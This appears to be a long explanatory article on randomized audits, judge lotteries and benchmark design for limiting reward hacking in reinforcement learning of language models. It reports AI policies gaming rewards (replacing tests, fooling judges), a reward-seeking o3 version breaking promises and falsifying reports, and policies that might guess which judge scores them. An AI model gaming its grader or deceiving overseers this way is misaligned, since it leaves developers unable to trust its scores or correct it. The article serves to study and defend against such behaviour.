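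A policy could in principle predict low-pass audits and hack mainly on easy problems, where most responses pass and audits are less likely. Li and colleagues found no sign of this on new problems. After training with low-pass audits, the policies tried to replace the tests in 0.02 percent of responses to the easiest third of problems and 0.19 percent of responses to the hardest third. But each run lasted only 40 steps, and the hack had nearly disappeared after ten, so the policies had little opportunity to learn where audits were less likely.

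## What randomness costs in variance

Random group audits suppressed hacking in LeetCode only after Li and colleagues scaled up the corrections to make up for the groups the audits missed. A scaled-up correction is right on average, but far too large in some updates and missing from others. Every random draw by an evaluator adds this kind of variance, and the amount depends on how the developer arranges the draw.

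### Useful variance and noise

Some variance in rewards is necessary because GRPO learns only from differences within a group. For pass-or-fail rewards, *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that the group's standard deviation sets the size of the learning signal. If a policy solves a problem 10 percent of the time, 43 percent of groups of eight answers contain no correct one and produce no update. If the evaluator added noise to each score, those groups would produce updates consisting entirely of noise.

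The law of total variance separates the two sources:

variance of the reward = variance of the responses' average rewards + average variance caused by the draw

The first term comes from the responses and the second from the evaluator. *RC-GRPO* (2026), a method for training agents to call tools, applies the same law to the rewards in a GRPO group.

Suppose the program picks one of two judges with equal probability. The judges agree on which of two answers is better, but one judge is more lenient.

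| | Lenient judge | Strict judge | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better answer | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Weaker answer | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

The averages of 0.7 and 0.6 have a variance of 0.0025. The draw moves each score 0.1 above or below its average, which adds 0.01. The evaluator therefore causes 80 percent of the total variance of 0.0125.

A developer can estimate how much of the variance in scores comes from the evaluator by scoring the same responses several times. *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) varies how the judging task is presented without changing its meaning, so any spread in a response's scores must come from the evaluator. It finds that this noise harms GRPO when it is large compared with the real differences in quality between responses in a group.

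### One draw per response or one per group

Suppose a group contains two answers with the same content, both worth 0.7. If the program draws a judge separately for each answer, half the time one answer gets 0.8 and the other 0.6. GRPO with division by the standard deviation then gives them advantages of +1 and −1. If the two texts matched word for word, the opposite updates would cancel, but if the wording differs, training favors one wording for no reason. If the program draws one judge for the whole group, both answers get the same score and an advantage of zero.

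Separate draws also obscure real differences between answers. In the table, a shared draw always ranks the two answers correctly, but separate draws rank the weaker answer higher a quarter of the time, when it gets the lenient judge and the better answer gets the strict one. With division, this lowers the better answer's average advantage from +1 to +0.5.

In general, the noise in a comparison is

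variance of the gap = variance of the first score + variance of the second score − 2 × their covariance

where the variances and the covariance come from the draw alone. With separate draws the covariance is zero. With a shared draw it is positive if the same judges are lenient on both answers, and their leniency cancels.

A shared draw doesn't remove the noise from judges' disagreement about which answer is better. In the earlier example, hack A scores 0.3 higher than the honest answer under one judge and 0.3 lower under the other two, and the gap varies just as much whether the two answers share a draw or get separate ones. A lottery can't discourage hack A without this disagreement, so some of its noise is unavoidable.

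### The variance of a random fine

Audits with a constant expected fine show how quickly noise grows as checks become rarer. If the expected fine is 1 and the audit probability is *p*, the fine must be 1 ÷ *p*. The average of the squared fine is p × (1 ÷ p)², or 1 ÷ *p*, and subtracting the squared average of 1 gives

variance of the fine = 1/p − 1 = (1 − p) ÷ p

The table applies this to the three settings that Wang, Du and colleagues compared, for a hack that the proxy overrates by one point beyond the tolerance. Their program scored 512 responses per step, and the fourth column assumes that 26 of them, about 5 percent, are such hacks. The last column gives the number of hacks needed for the average fine to typically come within 0.1 of its expected value.

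| Audit probability | Fine | Variance of the fine | Steps in which no hack is fined | Hacks needed for an error of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 50 | 49 | 59% | 4,900 |
| 5% | 20 | 19 | 26% | 1,900 |
| 20% | 5 | 4 | 0.3% | 400 |

At an audit rate of 2 percent, most steps therefore reinforce all 26 hacks, and occasionally a step fines one of them 50. The average fine would take about 190 steps to settle to within 0.1, compared with about 16 steps at an audit rate of 20 percent.

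The training runs contained updates of this kind. The most extreme advantage that Wang, Du and colleagues recorded was −28.7 with audits of 2 percent, −7.5 with audits of 20 percent and −1.3 without audits. They didn't divide advantages by the standard deviation, so nothing limited these values. A response that exceeds the tolerance by a little over half a point would get a fine of about 28 at 50 per point, but only about 3 at 5 per point.

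Errors that cancel in the rewards need not cancel in the policy. A few very large updates might balance the many that were too lenient if updates added up, but Li and colleagues point out that this fails once a program limits the size of each update or uses an optimizer that rescales it. An advantage of −28.7 then moves the policy much less than 28.7 times as far as an advantage of −1, and it reduces the effect of the other responses in that step.

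### Making each caught hack stand for the others

Pollsters face a similar problem when they interview only some of the population. If they interview one person in four, they can count each answer four times. Inverse-propensity weighting generalizes this by dividing each observation by its probability (or propensity) of selection. Li and colleagues trace it to a 1952 paper by the statisticians Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson. Applied to audits, it scales up the correction for each caught hack so that it also stands for the hacks that the program didn't check:

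corrected reward = pass reward + (target reward − pass reward) ÷ audit probability

In Countdown-Code, the number puzzle in which policies learned to change the target, a response that passes the cheap check gets 1.2 points. Li and colleagues wanted hacks to average −0.8, and they audited 28 percent of passes. A caught hack therefore gets

1.2 + (−0.8 − 1.2) ÷ 0.28 = −5.94

The other 72 percent of hacks keep their 1.2 points, and the average over all hacks is −0.8, as intended, so the correction is unbiased. However, random auditing gives a hack's reward a standard deviation of about 3.2 points, compared with a difference of only one point between passing and failing the cheap check.

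Weighting works well for measuring an average. In *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026), people label a random 12 percent of simulated agents' episodes, and a weighted correction adjusts predicted scores for all the episodes. The resulting quality estimates were off by about 0.02, compared with 0.077 for a method that relied on 4,800 labels from earlier episodes. But training has to use an estimate from each small batch, rather than a single estimate made after thousands of errors have averaged out.

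### How division cuts off the correction

GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which cancels much of this larger correction, as it does with a larger penalty. Li and colleagues prove that, with the sample standard deviation, no advantage in a group of *K* responses can be further from zero than (K − 1) ÷ √K, which is 2.47 for a group of eight.

Their example is a group of four hacks and four ordinary failures in which the audit catches one hack.

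| Response | Reward | Advantage without division | Advantage with division |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caught hack | −5.94 | −5.75 | −2.42 |
| Each of three uncaught hacks | 1.2 | +1.39 | +0.59 |
| Each of four failures | 0.2 | +0.39 | +0.17 |

The caught hack lowers the group's average so far that everything else in the group gets a positive advantage, and the uncaught hacks get a larger one than the failures. Without division, the caught hack's −5.75 more than offsets the uncaught hacks' positive advantages. Division cuts it to −2.42, which is too little to offset the 27 percent of draws in which the audit catches no hack and all four get +0.94.

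With the weighted correction, the four hacks' advantages add up to +0.13 when averaged over all possible draws, compared with −3.74 if the program audited every pass and +3.74 if it audited none. The correction removes nearly all of the incentive to hack in this group but doesn't reverse it. Weighting and a full audit both give a total of −2 without division.

Training runs in Countdown-Code were consistent with this calculation. Hacking fell to 0.8 percent when Li and colleagues used the weighted rewards without division, but stayed at 19 percent when they added division. Each figure comes from one run.

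### What noisy corrections cost in accuracy

A developer can avoid the cutoff by correcting the advantages after the division, as in the random group audits that worked in LeetCode. Li and colleagues take this method from *Audit the group, not the patch*, a 2026 blog post by Sakib, Ahmed and Rahman. If the program audits a group with probability *q*, then

corrected advantage = original advantage + (fully audited advantage − original advantage) ÷ q

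for an audited group, while an unaudited group keeps its original advantages. This matches a full audit on average, with or without division. But the variance of the corrected advantage is (1 − q) ÷ q times the squared change, the same factor as for a random fine.

The table compares these methods in Countdown-Code. The last column gives accuracy on new problems relative to low-pass audits, which check the groups with the fewest passes first. Ranges cover three runs.

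| Audit design | Passes audited | Late hacking | Accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-pass audits | 28% | Below 1% | – |
| Full audit | 100% | Below 2% | −2.2 to +2.1 |
| Weighted rewards, no division | 28% | Below 1% | −11.8 to −6.1 |
| Weighted advantages | 28% | 0.4–2.2% | −11.5 to −8.0 |
| Weighted advantages, more audits for low-pass groups | 28% | 0.3% | −1.2 (one run) |

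Both unbiased corrections reduced hacking, but the share of problems solved was 6 to 12 percentage points lower than with low-pass audits. In one pair of runs, accuracy was about 52 percent with low-pass audits and 41 percent with weighted rewards.

The full audit is the important control because the weighted advantages match its update on average. It did about as well as low-pass audits, so the policies lost accuracy because of the randomness of the estimate and how the program distributed the audits, not because the corrections had the wrong target. Li and colleagues couldn't identify which part of the randomness caused the loss.

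The length limit doesn't explain the poor results with weighted rewards. Many of the weighted policies' answers ran into it, but almost none became correct when allowed to continue. The missing division doesn't explain the results either, because low-pass audits also worked without division and were slightly more accurate. In LeetCode, weighted advantages caused no detectable loss of accuracy, but accuracy there hardly changed even when hacking was widespread, so that test could easily have missed a loss.

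Distributing the audits differently recovered most of the loss. Sakib, Ahmed and Rahman had studied how to reduce the variance of such estimates using fixed records of coding agents' work, without training a policy. They favored groups with more passes, according to Li and colleagues, who favored groups with fewer based on their own calculation. The best allocation therefore probably depends on the task. To set the audit probabilities, Li and colleagues checked all 5,250 passes in 1,000 groups, compared with 1,498 audits in the training run.

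Low-pass audits produce updates that vary little by chance but are somewhat biased, meaning that their average differs from that of a full audit. In this experiment, consistent but slightly biased updates trained a better policy than noisy updates that were correct on average.

### When the luckiest candidate wins

When a developer generates many candidates and keeps the one with the best score, noise also inflates the winning score and can hide a better candidate. Suppose 100 programs each have a true score of 0.70, and random noise with a standard deviation of about 0.05 affects each measured score. The winner will score about 0.83 on average, because the highest of 100 independent draws from a bell curve lies about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. With ten candidates the excess would be 1.5 standard deviations, and with 1,000 it would be 3.2. A program with a true score of 0.80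 would beat the 100 others only about a third of the time.

Ordinary training responds to a behavior's average reward, so luck mostly cancels over many samples. Selecting the highest-scoring candidate favors those whose scores vary widely, which can undo the benefit of drawing judges at random. Hack A loses to the honest answer on average because it fools only one judge in three. But if ten of the candidates use hack A and each gets its own randomly drawn judge, there is a 98 percent chance that at least one is scored by the judge it fools and wins. If all candidates shared one randomly drawn judge, the chance would be 33 percent.

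The same problem affects AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and an evaluator scores the results. Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention* advises users to make evaluation deterministic by fixing the random seeds, the numbers from which a computer generates its "random" choices. It also recommends running each evolved function twice on the same input and checking that the outputs match. This catches what the guide calls randomness hacking, where a program's own output varies from run to run.

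Fixed seeds give every candidate the same test, but a candidate can still do well because it happens to suit that test. Google Cloud therefore also advises checking the winners on held-out data after the experiment. In the example, a new score for the winner would average 0.70 instead of 0.83.

### The case for a fixed evaluator

A fixed evaluator makes scores reproducible. If the average reward on the same prompts falls from 0.62 to 0.55 between two checkpoints, the policy has changed. With a judge lottery, the drop may instead be due to a stricter judge. Reproducible scores also make bugs easier to find, since a developer can rerun a failed step and see the same rewards. If the developer later finds a flaw in the evaluator, they can identify exactly which earlier scores it affected.

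A fixed evaluator also treats equal work equally. This matters little during training, when the policy will produce thousands more responses, but it matters when a decision depends on a single score. A company whose model fails a safety test because it happened to get the strictest judge has a reasonable complaint, even if random assignment is fair on average.

Some developers keep the evaluator steady during training too. In *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on questions drawn from scientific documents. They used a single fixed judge, set its temperature to 0.1 to reduce the variance of the reward, and gave it the same rubric and source passage for every response in a group. The trained model also improved on four reasoning benchmarks unrelated to those documents, so training against a fixed evaluator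 can produce real gains.

Bhattarai and colleagues also show why a full rubric helps. If the judge's marking errors on different criteria are independent, they partly cancel in the total. The variance shrinks by a factor equal to the effective number of criteria:

effective number of criteria = (total weight)² ÷ sum of the squared weights

For the drug rubric with weights of 5, 3 and 2, the effective number of criteria is 100 ÷ 38, or about 2.6. For ten equally weighted criteria it is 10, and dropping half of them at random reduces it to 5. In this case, rubric dropout therefore doubles the variance from marking errors and adds noise from the choice of criteria. As with a panel of judges, averaging doesn't remove errors that the criteria share.

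### Ways to reduce the noise

Sharing a draw within each group removes differences in leniency and has no drawback. Yang and colleagues generate each draw from the prompt's ID and the training step. A developer who reruns the step therefore gets the same draw, so dropout doesn't have to make training harder to debug.

Gupta (2026) illustrates a limit of shared draws with a simple choice in *Marginally Correct Tool Caches Can Reverse Group-Normalized Policy Updates*. A safe option always earns 0.9. A risky one earns 1 with 80 percent probability and 0 otherwise, so it is worse on average. Gupta studies tools whose stored result is reused within a group, but a judge drawn once per group has the same effect. The table shows the average update when the policy initially chooses each option half the time. A positive number means the update moves the policy toward the risky option, which is the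 wrong direction.

| Responses in the group | Separate draws, with division | Shared draw, with division | Either, without division |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | +0.150 | +0.150 | −0.013 |
| 16 | +0.006 | +0.290 | −0.023 |
| 64 | −0.079 | +0.298 | −0.025 |

With a shared draw, the risky option beats the safe one in 80 percent of the groups that contain both. It loses by much more in the other 20 percent, but division discards that difference in size, as in the majority vote described earlier. Separate draws correct this once groups are large enough, but a shared draw doesn't. Without the division, the update goes in the right direction with either kind of draw. Gupta's results are exact calculations for single updates, not training runs.

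When all the responses in a group share one draw, a developer can average out its noise only by adding prompts, because each prompt gets its own draw. With 512 responses per step, the developer could use 16 prompts with 32 responses each or 64 prompts with 8 each. The second plan averages over four times as many draws, which cuts this part of the variance to a quarter.

Taking more samples reduces noise only in the part of the reward that is estimated from repeated samples. In *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026), that part makes up half of the reward, and the other half comes from a single run of a verifier. If the two halves are independent and start out equally noisy, even unlimited sampling can only cut the total variance by half.

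For audits, the developer can reduce the variance by checking more often and imposing smaller fines. At an expected fine of 1, raising the audit probability from 2 to 5 percent lowers the variance from 49 to 19 but requires two and a half times as many audits. Raising it from 5 to 20 percent requires four times as many audits and lowers the variance only from 19 to 4. This fits the experiment by Wang, Du and colleagues, in which most of the improvement came from the first increase. Lowering the expected fine also reduces the variance, which grows with the square of the expected fine, but it weakens the deterrent.

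Finally, a developer can randomize the evaluator during training and measure the results with a fixed one, as Yang and colleagues did with the full rubric. A judge lottery doesn't produce a full score during training, so the developer has to run the whole panel on a fixed set of prompts from time to time to get comparable scores. This requires extra judge calls, but only for a small share of the responses.

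## How the evaluated party learns the draw

Leakage can reveal the draw itself or only the odds. A student who steals tomorrow's exam paper knows the draw and can prepare for those questions alone, which defeats deterrence. If the student instead collects ten years of old papers, they learn what kinds of questions come up and how often. They still face an uncertain exam, but can prepare for the average one.

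### Clues about a single draw

In the inspection game, even a partial clue about which items the inspector would check made cheating profitable again. The supplier gains 1 by cheating on an unchecked item and loses 4 by cheating on a checked one, so the inspector needs to check 20 percent of items to deter cheating. The further the checking rate is above 20 percent, the more reliable the clue has to be to make cheating profitable.

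Suppose the inspector checks 25 percent to be safe, and the supplier has a clue that correctly predicts 70 percent of the time whether a check is coming. When the clue predicts no check, the chance of one is

(0.25 × 0.3) ÷ (0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 0.7) = 12.5%

Cheating on those items gains 1 − 5 × 0.125, or about 0.38 on average, and they make up 60 percent of the total. At a checking rate of 25 percent, any clue that is right more than 57 percent of the time makes some cheating profitable. At a rate of 50 percent, the clue would have to be right more than 80 percent of the time. Checking more often than the minimum therefore also protects against weak clues.

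During training, a program can draw the audit after the policy has finished writing, so the policy can predict the draw only from clues in the prompt or its surroundings. A model may also be able to tell whether anyone is checking at all, which is a harder problem. According to OpenAI, models' awareness of being evaluated has already influenced the results of alignment tests.

Hiding each draw doesn't stop the evaluated party from slowly learning what stays the same across draws. Chilean fish vendors learned which excuses inspectors accepted, and a policy may have learned to stay just below a fixed audit threshold. The average score across randomly drawn judges is also a stable target as long as the set of judges and the odds never change, so the remedy is to change the set.

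### Why published benchmarks neglect unlisted skills

Companies that build models learn about benchmarks in this slower way. Truong, Wang and colleagues (2026) model the problem as a game in *Strategic Evaluation*. An evaluator wants models that do well on everything users need but knows only some of the relevant tasks. The developer, who may know of other tasks, trains a model to get the highest expected score.

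If the evaluator publishes a fixed list of tasks, the score depends only on that list, so the developer has no reason to spend capacity on anything else, even if it knows that users need it. This problem can arise even if no one memorizes test questions. Truong and colleagues prove that for any published fixed list that leaves something out, the developer's best choice is in some cases not the best for society.

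One proposal is to keep the list of tasks private and draw one at random. The developer must choose a model before seeing the task, so it trains for every task it thinks might come up, weighting each by how likely it seems.

For example, suppose users need math, coding and medicine equally, but the evaluator has only math tasks. The developer can raise any skill from 0 to 1, but the squares of the three skill levels can't add up to more than 1. (The simulation by Truong and colleagues uses a similar limit.) The table shows the model the developer would build.

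| What the developer expects | Math | Coding | Medicine | Average for users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math, because the list is public | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Math 80%, coding 10%, medicine 10% | 0.98 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| Math or coding, equally likely | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0 | 0.47 |
| All three, equally likely | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Coding, by mistake | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.33 |

In the fourth row, the evaluator gets a balanced model even though it couldn't have tested two of the three skills. It does so only because the developer overestimates what the evaluator knows. A developer who guesses that the evaluator knows little besides math builds a much narrower model, and a developer who guesses wrong may serve users no better than it would under a public list.

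Truong and colleagues prove a limit on the loss to users:

loss ≤ 4 × B × distance between the developer's expectations and users' needs

Here B is the largest possible difference between two models' scores on any task. The distance is the share of probability that would have to move to turn one set of weights into the other. In the second row it is 0.47, all of which would have to move from math to the other two skills. The limit is loose. The loss can never be larger than B, so the formula gives no useful limit once the distance reaches 0.25. The actual loss in the second row is only 0.17.

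In this example, the developer aims more broadly because the list is secret. If the evaluator kept the list private and scored the model on every task in it, the developer would have the same expected score as with one random task and would choose the same model. If the evaluator published the list and then drew one task, the developer would train only for the list. Drawing a few tasks becomes useful when the evaluation is repeated, because each round reveals less of the list.

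### How much each round reveals

A score based on one task is very noisy. If the evaluator averages *k* randomly drawn tasks, then

variance of the score ≈ variance between tasks ÷ k

as long as *k* is a small part of the evaluator's set. But larger samples also teach the developer more about which tasks to expect. Truong and colleagues assume that the developer starts with expectations that match users' needs and gives them as much weight as *N* observations, where *N* is the number of possible tasks. After *t* rounds the developer has seen *kt* tasks, and the evidence from them makes up this share of its expectations:

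weight on observed tasks = kt ÷ (kt + N)

The loss to users is at most 4B times this share. The table assumes 1,000 possible tasks and a model whose scores on individual tasks have a standard deviation of 20 points.

| Tasks per round | Standard deviation of the score | Weight on observed tasks after 10 rounds | After 50 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 points | 1% | 5% |
| 10 | 6.3 points | 9% | 33% |
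| 25 | 4 points | 20% | 56% |
| 100 | 2 points | 50% | 83% |

The noise affects model rankings less than you would expect from these figures. If every model in a round gets the same tasks, an unusually hard draw lowers all their scores together, just as a harsh judge does when it scores every response in a group.

The growing weight also does harm only if the evaluator's tasks are a skewed sample of what users need. If the tasks are representative, a developer who learns their odds will train for what users need.

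When the tasks are skewed toward some areas, redrawing from the same set doesn't help, and neither does writing new questions of the same kind. New questions stop developers from using memorized answers but not from learning the mix of tasks. The evaluator has to add tasks in the areas it has neglected. Truong and colleagues suggest finding these areas through incident reports, coverage reviews and complaints from users, who are more likely to complain about worse failures.

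In their model, the evaluator finds one neglected area per round and shifts a share ρ of the test's weight toward it. This makes the test more representative and also makes the developer's old observations obsolete. The weight on observed tasks then levels off at about

k ÷ (k + ρ × N)

If each round draws 10 tasks from a pool of 1,000 and the evaluator replaces 1 percent of the pool each round, the share of the pool that the evaluated party has seen levels off at about 50 percent. If the evaluator replaces 10 percent each round, the share levels off at about 9 percent. If it never replaces any tasks, the share keeps rising toward 100 percent.

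To test the theory, Truong and colleagues used the results of 48 models on 13,542 questions from MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice benchmark. They estimated eight underlying skills from these results and built a pool of 400 tasks. The simulated evaluator knew only 90 of these tasks, which involved four of the eight skills.

In a single round, publishing more of the 90 tasks never got the developer to cover the other four skills. With a private random draw, a developer who knew about all eight skills and had enough sample tasks came close to the best result for users. Over 200 rounds without new tasks, the loss to users grew, and it grew faster when each round used more tasks. When the evaluator added tasks in neglected areas, the loss rose at first and then fell.

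Truong and colleagues also derived a formula for the best number of tasks per round, which balances noise against leakage. The formula is only a rough guide. It gave about 10 tasks when the evaluator shifted 1 percent of the weight per round, but 3 worked best in the simulation. It gave about 12 when the evaluator shifted 10 percent, but 34 worked best, although many other numbers did nearly as well.

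The worst results came from large samples and slow updates, and Truong and colleagues say many benchmarks work this way by default. HELM, a collection of benchmarks from Stanford, added only about 20 benchmarks in five years. But the study didn't train a language model. It simulated the developer with an equation that always gave the best choice for the information the developer had. Real companies also care about customers, who notice when a model is bad at something the benchmarks leave out.

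Unlike this developer, an ordinary policy in training has no expectations about tasks that never come up, because it learns only from rewards it has received. It has no incentive to satisfy a rubric criterion that the program never draws, even if the criterion is on a secret list. Overstating the test's breadth can influence a company, but not a policy unless it has learned to reason about how it will be scored.

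### Protecting a fixed test set

When good test data are too scarce to add tasks, an evaluator can instead limit what each score reveals. Information leaking through scores is a common problem in machine learning competitions, where teams submit many sets of predictions and see a score for each.

Exact scores reveal a lot about a test's answers. Suppose a test has 4,000 yes-or-no questions, and a team submits 400 sheets of random answers. Each sheet scores close to 50 percent, with some slightly above and some slightly below by chance. The team reverses every answer on the sheets that scored below 50 percent, then takes a majority vote on each question across all 400 sheets. The combined sheet will get about 60 percent on this test, although the team has learned nothing about the subject and would still get about 50 percent on new questions.

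In *The Ladder* (2015), Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt proposed a leaderboard that blocks this attack. It shows a team's best score so far and changes it only when a new submission beats it by more than a set margin. If the displayed score is 50 percent and the margin is 2.5 points, on average fewer than one of the 400 random sheets would change it, so the team has almost nothing to combine.

Blum and Hardt proved that the error in the displayed best score grows extremely slowly with the number of submissions, even if teams use every earlier result to design their next submission. Their method also worked well on real submissions from a competition on the website Kaggle.

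*The Reusable Holdout* (Cynthia Dwork and colleagues, 2015) addresses the broader problem of researchers who repeatedly check ideas against the same reserved data. Its method compares each result on the researcher's training data with the result on the reserved data. If the two are close, it returns only the training result, which reveals almost nothing new about the reserved data. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the reserved result with random noise added. After a set number of these noisy results, the researcher needs new reserved data.

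"The Reusable Holdout" demonstrated the problem with 10,000 meaningless measurements and randomly assigned labels. A researcher who kept the measurements that happened to match the labels in both the training data and the reserved data could build a classifier that seemed about 63 percent accurate on the reserved data. Its true accuracy was 50 percent, which is what the protected method reported.

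Noise helps here in a way it doesn't when a biased judge scores thousands of responses. It hides the influence of individual test items, and the limit on warnings keeps a researcher from averaging the noise away. But neither method makes a narrow test broader, since both protect the accuracy of a score on a fixed kind of data. Truong and colleagues draw the same distinction between overfitting to a dataset and specializing in the tasks it represents.

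These methods also can't supply the reward for training. GRPO relies on small score differences between similar responses, and a leaderboard that ignores small improvements would usually give them all the same score. The methods suit the separate check that a developer uses to compare training runs. If a developer tries 50 reward settings and keeps the one with the best gold score, showing only clear improvements makes that setting less likely to have won by luck.

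### Models that reason about their grader

Most of the policies in this field's experiments seem to learn hacks by trial and error. A more capable model might think about who is grading it and what the grader wants. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because, when the grader rewards the intended behavior, a model trying to please its grader behaves the same as a model trying to do what its developers intend.

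To separate the two, Højmark and colleagues changed what models believed about their graders. They wrote thousands of fictional documents, such as memos and news articles, and trained two copies of a model on opposite versions. In one version, the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other version swapped these preferences. The documents described the preferences but never showed a model acting on them.

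The researchers applied this method to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different stages of one reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool and then faced a coding task that it could complete only by breaking the promise. The table shows how often the model broke it.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
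|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version's honesty depended largely on what it thought the grader wanted. The pattern was similar in a test where the model could falsify reports.

Højmark and colleagues also used harmless coding habits, such as using single or double quotation marks, and set the grader's preference against that of users or the leadership, or against EU law. Across 14 kinds of coding task, later versions followed the grader's preference more strongly. When the documents set two of the other parties against each other, the results changed comparatively little during training. This suggests that the later versions had become more sensitive to graders specifically, not just better at absorbing documents.

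Training a model to hack its tests had a similar effect. In the unmodified open model gpt-oss-120b, changing the grader's supposed preference shifted one coding habit by 33 percentage points on average. After the model had learned to cheat by editing test files, the shift was 86 points. In Kimi K2.5, the shift rose only from 2 to 15 points.

The evidence that ordinary reinforcement learning increases reward-seeking comes from a single run. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of training, and didn't find the effect. Olmo may not be a reward-seeker, or the documents may not have changed its beliefs enough. Højmark and colleagues had to adjust their documents and training many times to get reliable results, and they warn that a negative result on a new model is hard to interpret.

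A reward-seeking model would respond to random evaluation more like a company or a taxpayer does. It could react to an announced audit before experiencing one, and a secret list of criteria might make it cover more of them. But it would also look for clues about the draw. Højmark and colleagues note that the usual remedy when a model has learned the wrong goal is to train it in more varied situations, where that goal leads to different behavior than the right one would. This may fail with a reward-seeking model, because it gets full reward in every situation if it predicts each grader correctly.

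### Whether variety favors modeling the grader

Recent work on how habits spread during training gives a reason to expect that variety could even encourage reward-seeking. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show that the Price equation from evolutionary biology describes the process. In its simplest form,

change in a trait's frequency = covariance between having the trait and the response's growth factor

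where the growth factor is the amount by which training multiplies a response's probability. If half of all responses have a trait, and training multiplies their probability by 1.02 and that of the others by 0.98, the covariance is 0.01 and the trait rises from 50 to 51 percent. The trait doesn't have to cause the higher reward. It only has to occur more often in responses that training makes more likely. Estimates from the equation closely matched the changes that Soubki and colleagues observed in models trained with GRPO.

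Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, presents a framework for measuring which training pressures make traits more common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favors strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. *Physics of RL* reached a similar hypothesis earlier with a toy model in which enough variety in training lets reward-seeking dominate, even if it is very rare at the start.

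Suppose training consists of 1,000 updates. In a single environment, a trick that works only there and a general strategy of working out what the grader rewards could each be reinforced up to 1,000 times. If the updates are spread evenly over ten environments, each with its own trick, any one trick can be reinforced at most 100 times, while the general strategy can still be reinforced up to 1,000 times.

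Randomized evaluators might have the same effect, although no published experiment appears to have tested this. Suppose three judges each have a different weakness. A hack that exploits one judge's weakness scores 1.0 with that judge and 0.4 with the other two, while an honest answer scores 0.7 with all three. The table shows the average scores.

| Strategy | One fixed judge | Random judge, no clues | Random judge, guessed correctly half the time | Random judge, always recognized |
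|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest answer | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Same hack every time | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Guess the judge and use the matching hack | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.0 |

Choosing the judge at random stops each narrow hack from getting more reward than honesty, as intended. But if the policy can guess the judge correctly more than half the time, guessing gets more reward than honesty, and training will reinforce whatever reasoning produces the guess. Under a fixed judge, the policy could get the same reward from a simple habit, without reasoning about judges. A developer might therefore replace many visible tricks with a general disposition to guess the judge, which is harder to notice. On tests designed to provoke grader-directed behavior, the two o3 versions reasoned openly about the grader in 30 to 32 percent of transcripts but acted to please it in 39 to 42 percent.

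Hiding the draw removes much of this danger. Without clues about which judge was drawn, a policy that models the grader can learn only about the average judge, and a hack that fools the average judge earns reward whether or not the policy reasons about the grader. Varying the judge also favors honest general strategies, such as reading the question more carefully. Which of these strategies spreads fastest probably depends on how common each is at the start, how much reward it earns and how much the prompt reveals about the judge. A direct test would train matching policies with fixed and randomized judges and then apply the method of Højmark and colleagues to both.

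### An evaluator that adapts

A random draw from a fixed pool gives a policy an average to exploit. An evaluator that learns during training can instead respond to what the policy is doing. Brown-Cohen and Kenton (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, describe such an experiment by a Google DeepMind team. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning in which an AI provides the feedback.)

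The policy, called Alice, proposes a solution to a competition math problem. A second model, Bob, criticizes it and tries to convince a language-model judge that Alice is wrong, even when she is right. The judge reads the exchange and decides whether Alice's solution is correct, and that decision determines the training reward. After training, the developer shows users only Alice's first answer, without the debate.

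For comparison, the team trained a policy whose solutions went straight to the judge. In every setup the team tried, the judge's reward kept rising, but true accuracy soon peaked and then fell. With debate, accuracy rose and then leveled off above that peak. Debate closed about 45 percent of the gap between the best accuracy from training with the judge alone and the best accuracy from training with the correct answers. If those two accuracies were 50 and 70 percent, for example, debate would reach 59 percent.

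The order of moves helps explain the improvement. A judge drawn from a pool applies the same standards whatever the policy has learned, but Bob, the critic, sees the solution from Alice, the policy, before choosing what to attack. Training rewards him for objections that work against her current habits. If Alice starts hiding a gap in her proofs behind confident wording, Bob can gain by pointing it out. In this design, information leaks from the policy to the critic instead of the reverse, because Alice writes her solution without seeing Bob's objections.

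But the judge stays fixed, and Bob can exploit it too. He used bold type and capital letters and insisted that solutions contained catastrophic flaws. In preliminary runs that didn't limit the length of his visible criticism, he hacked the judge and Alice's accuracy collapsed. The reported results required such a limit, which didn't apply to his private reasoning. Brown-Cohen and Kenton worry that the limit may also prevent him from explaining subtle errors.

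The auditor in the coding experiment by Agarwal and colleagues had less opportunity to do this because it had to produce a test that the code failed, whereas Bob only has to persuade the judge. An adaptive critic therefore seems most reliable when the judge can verify its objections, for example by running a test or checking one step of a proof.

The experiment used competition math, so it could measure true accuracy, which is stronger evidence than a gold judge's opinion. This choice leaves open how well debate works for essays or medical advice, where judges are harder to correct. The experiment compared debate with a single judge working without a critic, so it doesn't show whether debate would beat a random panel given the same amount of computation.
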